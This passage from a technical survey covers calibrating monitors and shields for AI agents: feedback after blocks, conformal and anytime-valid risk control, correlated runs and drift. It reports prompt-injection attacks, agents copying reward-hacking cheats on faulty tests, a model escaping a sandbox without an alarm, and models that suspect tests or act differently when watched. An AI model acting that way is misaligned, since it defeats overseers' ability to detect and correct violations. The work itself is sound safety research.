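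After a block, an agent can also go on to complete the user's task or fail to complete it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed an agent after interventions by AttriGuard, a defence against planted instructions. In the condition where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and all nine runs ended without the result the user wanted. The runs came from only 14 tasks, so the exact proportions mean little, but a count of blocks would not have shown how the runs ended. In a separate review of 300 coding runs, *AgentGuard* (2026) found that 55 lost harmless work after an intervention.

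Interventions can even change how the monitor behaves. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a block could cause the next batch of tool calls to skip the usual check. This happened to 18 of the 168 privileged calls in the monitored runs. An operator who calibrated only on unmonitored runs would never encounter this bug.

### Two agents that differ only after a block

Ray proves that no number of unmonitored runs is enough to determine how well a monitor will work in a closed loop. The proof compares two systems, A and B, with two steps each. The judge gives every action the same score, so it can't distinguish violations from acceptable actions. In both systems, the first action is a violation with probability q. If the monitor allows the first action, the second is always acceptable.

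Without a monitor, the two systems produce identical runs, and the judge is equally accurate on both. They differ only if the monitor blocks the first action. System A then always proposes an acceptable action, while system B proposes a violation with probability p. The table shows the run-level risk with q at 10% and p at 50%.

| Monitor's policy | Risk in system A | Risk in system B |
|---|---|---|
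| Allow both actions | 10% | 10% |
| Block the first, allow the second | 0% | 50% |
| Block both actions | 0% | 0% |

The same policy removes all the risk in one system and multiplies it by five in the other. To bring the risk to zero, the monitor has to block an average of 0.9 acceptable actions per run in system A and 1.4 in system B. In general, these averages are 1 − q for A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B. No statistical method that uses only unmonitored runs and the judge's scores on them can determine which average applies, because its input is the same for both systems. The operator needs either runs in which a monitor blocked something or an assumption about how the agent responds to being blocked.

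The example uses a useless judge to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent's response to a block matters because judges make mistakes. With a perfect judge, the monitor would catch the second violation too, so both systems would reach zero risk without unnecessary blocks.

Ray's per-step certificate can remain valid under this kind of feedback because its bound on the judge's miss rate doesn't depend on when violations occur. But it assumes that the violations an agent proposes after a block resemble those in the calibration data, which is doubtful when the agent has just learned why the monitor rejected its last attempt. The step count must also include retries, which further increases the sample size needed for a divided budget.

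### The best policy when the agent's response is known

If the operator knows how the agent responds to a block, they can calculate the best monitor. Ray describes a run using a finite set of states, which cover the environment, the agent's memory and whether a violation has already occurred. Each decision to allow or block leads to the next state with known probabilities. The monitor can't observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief, the probability of each state given all proposals and scores so far.

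Let mₜ(b, d) be the probability that the monitor has belief b at step t and makes decision d. Multiplying the cost and risk of each decision by these probabilities and adding up the results gives the total cost and the run-level risk. A linear program finds the mₜ(b, d) that minimise the total cost while keeping the risk within its limit. Its constraints also require the probability of each belief to equal the probability of reaching it from the step before. The solution needs at most two fixed policies, with a random choice between them at the start of each run.

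The resulting rule blocks an action if

v · p − w · (1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where p is the probability that the action is a violation, v the price the calculation puts on a violation, and w the cost of blocking an acceptable action. The last term, Γ, is the expected cost of the rest of the run after a block minus the expected cost after allowing the action. If blocks tend to provoke worse proposals, Γ is positive and the monitor should block less readily. If they tend to produce safer ones, Γ is negative and it should block more readily. An ordinary fixed threshold ignores this term.

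#### A worked retry model

Ray's worked example has at most two proposals. Allowing one ends the run, and blocking the first produces a second.

| First score | Share of runs | First proposal is a violation | After a block, second proposal is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

The judge gives the second proposal a score of 20% in both cases, although the real probability of a violation is 60% in one and 2% in the other.

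Suppose a monitor blocks only actions with high scores. If each run ended at the first block, the risk would be 12%, from violations with low scores. An operator who replayed unmonitored runs would also estimate 12%. If the agent can retry after a block, the risk is 36%. The monitor blocks the first proposal in 40% of runs, and in 60% of those the agent then proposes a violation that scores only 20% and gets through, which adds 24 percentage points to the risk.

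The next table gives the lowest cost that keeps the risk at 5% for three kinds of monitor.

| What the monitor's decision can depend on | Acceptable proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| All scores so far | 0.551 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.863 |
| The current score, with the same threshold at both steps | 1.137 |

The best monitor always blocks both proposals if the first score is high. If the first score is low, it allows the first proposal in about 35% of runs. Otherwise it blocks the first and allows the second, because a retry after a low score is almost always safe. A monitor that doesn't store the first score can't follow this policy, because it can't distinguish a retry with a 60% risk from one with a 2% risk.

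These numbers come from a model Ray made up to check the theory, so they aren't estimates for any real agent. An operator would have to estimate the response probabilities from monitored runs, with the same sampling errors as any learned chain. The example is still a good reason to record earlier blocks within a run, since a harmless-looking retry can be dangerous if the attempt before it looked bad.

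### Rerunning an agent with the monitor in place

Ray also ran a real agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in a closed loop on AgentDojo tasks with instructions planted in the tool outputs. The monitor dropped any tool call whose score reached the threshold, and the agent then continued. Ray ran 949 episodes in each condition, comparing a strict monitor based on a 3-billion-parameter judge with a lighter one based on a 7-billion-parameter judge.

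| Monitor | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter (7B judge, λ = 0.7) | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict (3B judge, λ = 0.5) | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. Its judge still did better than chance. Randomly blocking the same share of calls in each group of tasks would have let through about 14 of the 45 attacks, assuming each needed only one call. The lighter monitor's reduction from 45 to 30 was not statistically significant.

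Much of the drop in task completion brought no gain in safety. In the 560 episodes set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a monitor. The strict monitor still blocked 85% of calls in those episodes, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

A good result on recorded data didn't carry over to the closed loop either. Gemma-2-9B was among the better judges in Ray's test on written instructions, with an AUROC of 0.81. Ray then tried it in the closed loop at three high thresholds on two groups of tasks, and no setting significantly reduced attacks. On banking tasks, the strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes.

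#### Failures that appeared only with a monitor

To look for attacks that the monitor caused, Ray reran the three groups of tasks where attacks could succeed and matched each monitored episode with an unmonitored one. Of the 389 pairs, 34 had a successful attack only without the strict monitor and 5 only with it. For the lighter monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Replaying recorded runs could never reveal the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor, because replay can only remove attacks already in the recordings.

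These cases are weaker evidence than Ray claims that blocking steered the agent into new attacks, because the agent's behaviour also varied between identical runs. Without a monitor, attacks succeeded in 45 of the 389 pairs the first time and 38 the second, so the outcome changed in at least seven pairs. This variation could explain all five cases under the strict monitor and the nearly even split under the lighter one. Sankar and colleagues had the same problem. Their largest model solved 43 tasks with bare denials that it failed in the version with hints, but in 35 of those failures the shield had denied nothing. Repeating the unmonitored condition several times would show how many failures to expect from chance alone.

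Ray's mathematical result doesn't depend on this experiment. The reruns leave open how often blocking causes new violations in practice.

### Conformal policy control

Sometimes an operator can predict how a change will affect the data. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent with a safe policy and a new one that performs better but may be riskier. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The operator doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but does know how often each policy would choose it. The operator can therefore estimate the new policy's risk from data collected under the safe policy, by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often than the safe policy would.

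The method combines the two policies by capping the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescaling the capped probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting policy is close to the safe one when β is small and close to the new one when β is large.

Suppose the office assistant's safe policy asks for confirmation before 95% of outside emails and sends the other 5% directly. The new policy would ask in 40% of cases and send 60% directly. With β at 2, the cap on sending directly is 10%. The cap on asking is above 40%, so it has no effect. Rescaling 10% and 40% to total 100% gives a policy that sends 20% of emails directly and asks for confirmation before the other 80%.

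Now suppose the operator has 500 recorded emails from the safe policy. The assistant sent 25 of them directly, 5 of those caused harm, and none of the others did. The compromise would send emails directly four times as often, so each of the 25 gets a weight of 4. The other 475 get a weight of 0.84, and all the weights add up to 500. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the calculation adds one imaginary failure, here with the largest weight:

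(5 × 4 + 4) / (500 + 4) = 4.8%.

This is within a 5% limit. At β = 3 the calculated risk is 6.5%, so a search through whole numbers selects β = 2. The search has to start with the smallest β and stop at the first failure. If the operator instead estimated the risk at every β and picked the largest that looked safe, the choice would favour policies whose risk the data happened to underestimate.

Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, the average risk of the chosen policy is at most

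α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, β would change if one calibration case were different. With a 5% limit and an ε of 1%, the bound is just under 6%. The proof also requires a safe policy whose risk really is within the limit, and a stable mix of situations. It applies to exact weights, which take too long to compute when the data come from several rounds of policies, so the researchers approximate them.

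In the experiments, the method kept violations near the chosen limit when an algorithm selected training data and when a small language model designed sequences that imitate problems in protein engineering. Without the method, over 80% of the language model's designs broke the constraints. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits that high are much looser than an operator would accept for leaked emails, and none of the experiments involved an agent using tools.

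The method can't remove the obstacle that Ray identified, because it only reweights situations that occurred in the data. If no monitor blocked anything in those runs, no weighting can show what the agent does after a block. In principle, an operator could apply the same idea to the monitor's decisions by recording runs in which a cautious monitor blocks actions with known probabilities. The weights would then correct for how often a new monitor would make the same decisions. But a run's weight is the product of the weights for each decision, which can grow large in long runs. If the new monitor were 10% more likely to make each of 40 recorded decisions, the run would get a weight of about 45, and a few such runs could dominate the estimate.

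### Calibrating with the monitor switched on

The most direct remedy is to collect the calibration runs with the monitor running as it will in deployment, including its warnings and retries. At a fixed threshold, new monitored runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. If the runs are also independent, the binomial limit applies as before, so 59 clean monitored runs are enough for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. This approach needs no assumption about how the agent reacts to the monitor.

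Choosing the threshold is difficult because runs recorded at one threshold don't show how the agent behaves at another. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. In its example, a self-driving car's plan depends on how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour depends on the plan.

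If there are only a few candidate thresholds, the operator can test each on a separate set of monitored runs, starting with the strictest, as in Kotte's fixed-order testing. This procedure remains valid even if feedback makes the risk rise and fall unpredictably with the threshold. Testing five candidates would take at least 295 labelled runs. Because some of these runs may contain real violations, the operator should do them in a test environment where emails and payments have no outside effect.

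Another approach is to recalibrate repeatedly until the threshold stops changing. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) does this for vehicles that react to one another, collecting new data under each new threshold. Its safety guarantee applies once the process has settled, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that it may never settle. Other methods adjust the threshold continuously during operation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee of one such method, AdaptNC, covers only the average error over a long period, so the office assistant could leak data often in its first week and still meet a limit of that kind.

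### Loosening the threshold in stages

A staged procedure can keep the risk within its limit all the way through. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, developed one for decisions that change the population they apply to, such as a bank's lending rules. It starts at a threshold known to be safe, which for a monitor could mean blocking everything. At each stage, the operator collects data under the current threshold λ_old and moves to a more permissive λ_new only if

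observed risk at λ_new + statistical margin + τ · (λ_new − λ_old) ≤ α.

The observed risk comes from applying the new threshold to the data collected under the old one. The last term allows for the change in behaviour that the new threshold will cause. If the observed risk is 2%, the statistical margin is 2 percentage points and τ is 0.2, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 brings the total to exactly 5%.

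If τ is larger than the true rate at which behaviour changes, then with high probability every threshold along the way is safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is usually unknown and suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. They tested the procedure on predictions of credit default, where experts may have some idea of how borrowers react. It is much harder to guess how strongly a language model will react to a slightly different monitor.

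The proof for stopping at the first alarm suggests a way to measure this effect. Given the same random draws, monitors with thresholds of 0.30 and 0.35 produce the same run until the agent proposes an action that scores between the two. The risk at 0.35 can therefore exceed the risk at 0.30 by at most the share of runs at 0.30 that contain such a score. If 5 of 500 runs at 0.30 contain one, the 95% upper limit for that share is about 2.1%. Loosening the threshold to 0.35 would then add at most 2.1 percentage points of risk at that confidence level, whatever the agent does afterwards. The operator also needs an upper limit for the risk at 0.30, and new runs at 0.35 before loosening the threshold again.

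Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit the effect of each change in a similar way for physical systems. After every update, their method recalibrates a car's safety distance and adds a margin proportional to the change in the car's planned controls, so limiting the size of each update keeps the margin small. The method needs a safe starting plan and a known bound on how strongly pedestrians react to a small change in the car's movement. Such a bound is plausible when a car brakes slightly earlier, but much less plausible for a language model, because changing one word in a warning could lead to a completely different next action. Counting the runs in which a new threshold would change a decision does not require such a bound.

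## When runs influence each other or conditions change

Fifty-nine clean runs establish a 5% limit at 95% confidence only if the runs are independent and future runs come from the same distribution. Runs by copies of the office assistant that share notes are not independent, and a new model, tool or kind of request can change the distribution.

### What 500 related runs are worth

Suppose 25 offices each use their own copy of the assistant, and the operator records 20 runs from each. Runs in the same office share a memory. If a note in that memory wrongly lists an outside address as internal, the assistant may leak data to that address in many runs, and a judge that relies on the same note may miss every leak.

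The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike outcomes are within an office than between offices. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all the runs in an office always turn out the same way. An average over n runs in groups of m is as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. With ρ at 0.2, the 500 runs carry the information of 500/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 104. At a true miss rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimate rises from 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points.

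Recording more runs from the same offices barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 runs from each office, the operator has 2,500 runs but an effective sample size of only 120, and more runs from those offices can't raise it above 125. Recording runs from additional offices increases it much more.

The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so putting it into the binomial formula gives a rough guide, not a proven limit. If none of the 500 runs contains a miss, the binomial formula for independent runs gives an upper limit of 0.6% at 95% confidence. But if a bad note would cause a miss in every run of an office, the 500 runs count as only 25 clean offices, and the upper limit is 11.3%.

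A valid approach is to treat each office as one case, with a loss equal to the share of its runs that contain a missed violation. If the offices are exchangeable, conformal risk control then limits the average risk for a run in a new office. The requirement is

(1 + sum of the 25 office losses) / 26 ≤ 5%,

so the losses can add up to at most 0.3, which is 6 misses among the 500 runs. With 500 exchangeable runs, the same limit would allow 24.

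### Agents that copy one another

Shared records can spread violations as well as mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that included one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which was forbidden, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions.

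When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated when the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In a controlled comparison with GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86%. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

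An operator who calibrates on agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate how often the same agents break rules in a team. The correlation within teams can also be much higher than 0.2. Suppose one team in ten saw an accepted cheat, and agents broke rules 94% of the time in those teams and 4% of the time in the others, but otherwise acted independently. The within-team correlation would then be 0.64, and 500 runs from 25 teams of 20 would give only about as much information as 38 independent runs.

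Misses may be less correlated than violations. If the judge missed 10% of the cheats, each independently of the others, the correlation between misses in a team would be only 0.06, and the effective sample size would be about 240. But a judge that misses one cheat may well miss others based on the same trick. In one of Vaid's experiments, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so the cheats weren't exact copies, but it isn't clear how much a judge's errors would vary as a result.

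Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This is a good reason to keep blocked actions out of any memory that other agents use.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. For calibration, these roughly 3,000 agents count as at most 12 independent cases, and early rounds don't represent later ones.

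These experiments show that copying can cause violations, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Agents have also influenced each other outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how a shared library spread one agent's cheat to others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. It cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

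### Reweighting old runs

If only the mix of tasks changes, an operator can reuse old runs by giving more weight to the kinds of task that have become more common. Suppose 50 of the 500 calibration runs from May involve customer records, but half of all runs in June do. Each May run with customer records gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so the weights still add up to 500.

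Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is now

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here it is about 180, because 50 runs supply half the total weight. To keep the average risk below 5%, the operator adds an imaginary failure with the largest weight, as in conformal policy control:

(sum of the missed runs' weights + 5) / (500 + 5) ≤ 5%.

This allows four misses in runs with customer records if there are no others.

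The calculation is valid only if the operator knows the new mix and each kind of run behaves as it did in May. It also can't cover kinds of run missing from the May data.

#### The drift bound of ToolChain-CRC

ToolChain-CRC, the whole-run method of Opoku and Banahene, doesn't require the operator to know the new mix. It describes each run by features of its request, retrieved documents, tool calls and answer, and gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. Similarity alone doesn't make the weighted runs representative, so the guarantee includes an allowance for the remaining difference:

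risk ≤ α + L · W.

W is the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L is the fastest rate at which risk can change with distance. For this to hold with probability 1 − δ, the weighted loss in the calibration data must also be below α by at least

√(ln(m/δ) / (2 n_eff)),

where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff the effective sample size.

This second margin is already large. It takes up 7.3 percentage points of the 8% risk target with 100 candidate thresholds, 95% confidence and an effective sample size of 705, which was the average in one of the paper's tests. In the test with a working agent loop, the effective sample size averaged 321, which would raise the margin to 10.9 points. That exceeds the target, so no threshold could qualify.

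Opoku and Banahene estimated the whole allowance, including the sampling margin, in a test where retrieval and tool use became harder partway through. They compared windows of 60 calibration runs to see how quickly failure rates changed with the features, and took the 90th percentile of these rates of change as L. After the change in conditions, the median allowance was 0.675. Adding this to the risk target of 0.08 gives a limit of about 75%, which is useless as a certificate, and the system accepted only 2.3% of the later runs.

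Even the 75% isn't guaranteed. One in ten comparisons between windows suggested a larger L than the estimate, and L could be different after the change. The researchers also replaced W with the distance between average features, which is never larger than W and can be zero even when the two sets of runs differ. They recommend treating the allowance as a warning, and here it did rise after the change. A low value would be weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the features might not include whatever had changed.

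Weighting also added little protection in one component test. Scoring whole runs instead of final answers cut the risk from 11.1% to 0.4%, and adding weighting and the sample-size correction cut it only to 0.2%.

#### When every prediction set misses

Old thresholds can fail completely on new data. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li applied traffic classifiers calibrated on one dataset to a different one. In all 12 combinations tested, the prediction sets always left out the correct label, even where the classifier's top choice was right 78% of the time.

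The two figures are compatible because a label enters the set only if the model is confident enough in it. On the new data, the models were rarely confident enough in any label, so 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. An operator would have noticed this without any labelled data and could have sent those cases to a person.

A monitor that acts only on high risk scores has no such obvious symptom. If a change makes the office assistant's judge give lower scores to everything, the monitor acts less often. The operator can watch for this by comparing current scores with those from calibration. But that comparison can't reveal an increase in violations among runs that score the same as before. An attacker who manipulates the judge's input also breaks exchangeability by choosing runs to fool the judge.

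### Adjusting the threshold after every run

Another approach is to correct the threshold as errors occur. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that change over time. It replaces the fixed target α with a working target αₜ, updated after each run:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if run t contained a missed violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The operator sets each threshold using the working target in place of the real one. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.95 percentage points and a run without a miss raises it by 0.05. If the working target falls to zero or below, the monitor acts on everything.

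This rule limits the average miss rate however the data change. Adding up the updates over T runs gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αT₊₁) / (γT).

The working target can't move more than γ below 0 or above 1, so the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the working target starts at 5%, the bound after 1,000 runs still allows the average miss rate to deviate from the target by 0.96/10, or 9.6 percentage points, in either direction. The limit in the dangerous direction is tighter in this case, because the working target can fall by at most 6 points, from 5% to −1%. The average miss rate can therefore be at most 0.6 points above the target.

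But the average miss rate can stay within the target even when the monitor misses many violations in a row. Suppose the office assistant has no violations in its first 900 runs, which raises the working target to 50%. Only 10% of its 500 calibration runs contained violations, so any working target above about 10% allows a monitor that never acts. The monitor has therefore been off since about run 100. The assistant then gains access to customer records and starts leaking them in every run. However good the judge is, the monitor stays off for the first 42 leaks. If it catches every leak after that, the miss rate over 1,000 runs is 4.2%, well within the target.

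Adaptive methods are better suited to forecasts, where an occasional error does little harm. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu used adaptive conformal inference to predict the quality scores of 50 agents. Their prediction intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases and then settled again.

### Resetting the threshold as labels arrive

An ordinary PAC bound covers a threshold set once, from a sample of fixed size. If the operator labels more runs every week and resets the threshold each time, every reset is another chance for the true risk to exceed the limit α. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) provides a bound that covers the whole sequence of thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, they all have a true risk of at most α, however long the operator keeps collecting data.

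The method requires the observed miss rate to be below α by a safety margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log log n / n), where n is the number of labelled runs so far. The researchers prove that if a fixed schedule of margins shrank any faster and the operator kept adding data forever, the true risk would be certain to exceed α at some point.

For the office assistant's 5% limit at 95% confidence, the formula needs at least 138 labelled runs to give a usable threshold, compared with 59 for a threshold set once. The table shows the disadvantage at 500 independent runs.

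| What the guarantee covers | Misses allowed in 500 runs |
|---|---|
| Average risk over calibration draws | 24 |
| One threshold, with 95% confidence | 16 |
| Every threshold from 500 runs onwards, with 95% confidence | 11 |
| Every threshold from the first run onwards, with 95% confidence | 8 |

The operator can get the third guarantee by deciding in advance not to set a threshold before run 500.

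Hultberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and image classification, not on agents. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a small increase in sample size made up for the extra margin.

The main version assumes that all runs are independent draws from the same distribution, so it allows the sample to grow but not the agent to change. A second version allows the deployment data to differ from the calibration data, but the operator must know the exact weights that relate them. Handling incorrect weights remains an open problem.

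### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. In its example, a hospital updates its own medical question-answering model every week and wants at most 5% of the released answers (the accepted cases) to fail an automatic check.

The method keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds. An e-process here measures the evidence that a threshold is safe. Each answer that the threshold would release multiplies the evidence by

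1 − b(F − α),

where F is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and b is a bet chosen before the result is known. Passes raise the evidence and failures lower it. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe threshold is unlikely ever to gather much evidence. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has gathered enough, and releases nothing if none has.

Strict limits require a lot of data. With δ at 5%, the evidence for a threshold must reach 600. At a 5% limit and the largest bet the paper's rule allows, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.026, so certification takes at least 247 passes. The rule chooses much smaller bets when the limit is this strict, so even with no failures, each pass adds only about 0.28% to the evidence and certification takes about 2,300 passes. An operator can collect some or all of these passes before deployment.

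#### What the method assumes

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds α by more than a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It doesn't require exchangeability, but it does require that the model change only between answers and that higher risk scores always correspond to higher failure rates.

A safe threshold must also stay safe until the next scheduled restart, except for any decline the operator has allowed for in advance. This condition excludes much of the drift an operator would worry about. In the paper's test with a mathematics model, the highest safe threshold fell three times over eight rounds of fine-tuning. Restarting more often helps, but each restart cancels every certificate, and re-establishing them takes roughly 100 to 400 answers.

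#### Safe streams and silent ones

On eight sets of specialist questions, the failure rate stayed within the limit throughout all 480 test streams. At the main comparison's limits of 5% to 25%, the system released an average of 53% of answers. The failure rate also stayed within limits of 15% to 40% in 100 streams from models that the researchers fine-tuned during the test. Those streams reshuffled answers from only five experiments, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests, and reshuffling removes some of the drift.

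The hardest test used medical and mathematics questions in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders, with ten streams for each.

| Method | Streams that exceeded the limit at some point (of 160) | Orders in which it released nothing (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 |
| Release everything | 160 | 0 |

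Khosravi and Huo state that their method stays within the limit and keeps releasing answers in every test, but the last column contradicts the claim about releasing answers. The results are still good evidence that the method stops when it should. The comparison puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage, because it was never designed to keep the failure rate among released answers below a limit at every moment.

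#### The need for timely labels

Every answer needs a label, including those the system holds back, because labels on released answers alone can't show that a more permissive threshold is safe. Labels can arrive late, but they then describe the model as it was when it produced those answers. If the operator checks a random 10% of answers, the guarantee still holds, but certification can take up to ten times as long.

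An automatic check could supply such labels for the office assistant's payment cap, but a shield already enforces that rule. The rule about private data needs human reviewers, who may take days, so the assistant could leak data many times before the first label arrives. A language model would be faster than the reviewers, but Khosravi and Huo leave such fallible checks as an open problem.

### Models that suspect a test

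A miss rate measured on one model may not hold for a newer one. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models tasks that involved breaking out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary use, but an operator who changes models should still expect to recalibrate the monitor.

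Recalibrating on test runs has its own weakness, because the agent may recognise them as tests. In one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

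Suppose the office assistant suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks one in 10% of the runs it takes to be real. Five hundred test runs would then contain about two violations. With a 5% limit on missed violations, conformal risk control would choose a monitor that never acts, because missing both violations would still be well within the limit. If the assistant never suspected a test in real use, 10% of runs would contain a missed violation.

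A sandbox is the safest place to collect calibration runs, but an agent may easily recognise it and behave differently there. The test runs would then be exchangeable with one another but not with real runs, and collecting more of them would only make the operator more confident in a wrong estimate. Labelling a random sample of real runs avoids this problem but finds violations only after they have happened.

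## Combining the parts into one certificate and checking it

The office assistant's operator uses a shield for payments and revoked access, and a judge for private data. The operator now needs to show that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of runs contain a violation that the combined monitor lets through. The operator gives each source of failure a share of the 5% and uses data to show that each source stays within its share.

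### A certificate for the office assistant

The shield checks every payment and every outgoing email. If an email passes, the judge scores it for private data, and a score at or above λ ends the run before the email leaves. A violation can still get through if the shield receives a wrong fact or the judge scores a leak too low. The calibration data may not cover a new kind of run, so the budget includes an allowance for drift.

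| Source of failure | Share of runs | Chance that the sample misleads | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shield inputs | 1% | 1% | 459 runs with no violation |
| Judge misses | 3% | 4% | 500 labelled runs with at most 8 misses |
| New kinds of run | 1% | – | a count of all runs |
| **Total** | **5%** | **5%** | |

The first column of percentages gives the limits on failures in future runs, and the second gives the shares of the confidence budget δ. The operator has to fix both splits before looking at the results. All the sample sizes assume independent runs.

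Despite the shield's proof, an agent can still break the payment and revocation rules if the shield receives a wrong input, such as a second name for the same supplier, or if the agent uses a channel that bypasses the shield. The operator can look for both problems by comparing each run with the bank's records and the log of revocations. A program can do this without human labels, so testing more than the minimum of 459 runs takes little extra work. A larger sample also makes a good shield more likely to pass. A shield that fails in one run in 1,000 is ten times better than the limit requires, but it has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 459 runs, and the minimum sample permits no violations. With 2,000 runs, the same limit permits 9 violations, and this shield would almost certainly pass.

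To set the judge's threshold, people label 500 runs recorded with the shield on and the judge scoring without raising alarms. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the misses, which are runs where a leak would have gone out before the first alarm. The operator then deploys the highest threshold with at most 8 misses. If the true miss rate were 3%, a sample of 500 runs would contain 8 or fewer misses only 3.5% of the time, which is within the 4% allowed.

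The last percentage point covers runs that use a tool or mailbox absent from the calibration data. The operator counts every such run as a failure. If they make up at most 1% of runs and the rest still behave like the calibration runs, the total risk is at most 0.99 × 4% + 1%, or 4.96%. A program can enforce this limit by passing any further runs of that kind to a person. But the count doesn't detect a change in what users ask for with the same tools, such as more frequent requests for customer records. A new version of the underlying model affects every run, so it needs a new certificate. Estimating the allowance from data may not help, because Opoku and Banahene's estimate for ToolChain-CRC was 67.5 percentage points.

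A learned Markov chain can give early warning without using any of the 5% if it can only end runs. Ending a run early can prevent a violation but can't add one, so the limit holds even if the chain's predictions are useless. However, its errors can stop the assistant from completing tasks. If the chain warns the assistant and lets it continue, the operator has to record new calibration runs with the warnings switched on.

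#### Calibrating the judge behind the shield

The shield has to be on during calibration too, because a refused payment can change the emails that the assistant sends afterwards.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using a simulated aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image. Conformal prediction turns the estimate into a set of positions that contains the true position with a chosen probability, and a shield allows only actions that are acceptable from every position in the set. The researchers could not prove that each allowed action is safe with that probability, because their calibration data come from an unshielded agent acting at random, and a shielded agent visits different positions. They suggest collecting new data with the shield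 on and recalibrating repeatedly, but leave open whether this would work.

Their shield depends on the calibrated perception, so each recalibration changes which actions the shield allows. The office assistant's shield doesn't depend on the judge, so the operator can finalize the shield first and then calibrate the judge behind it once.

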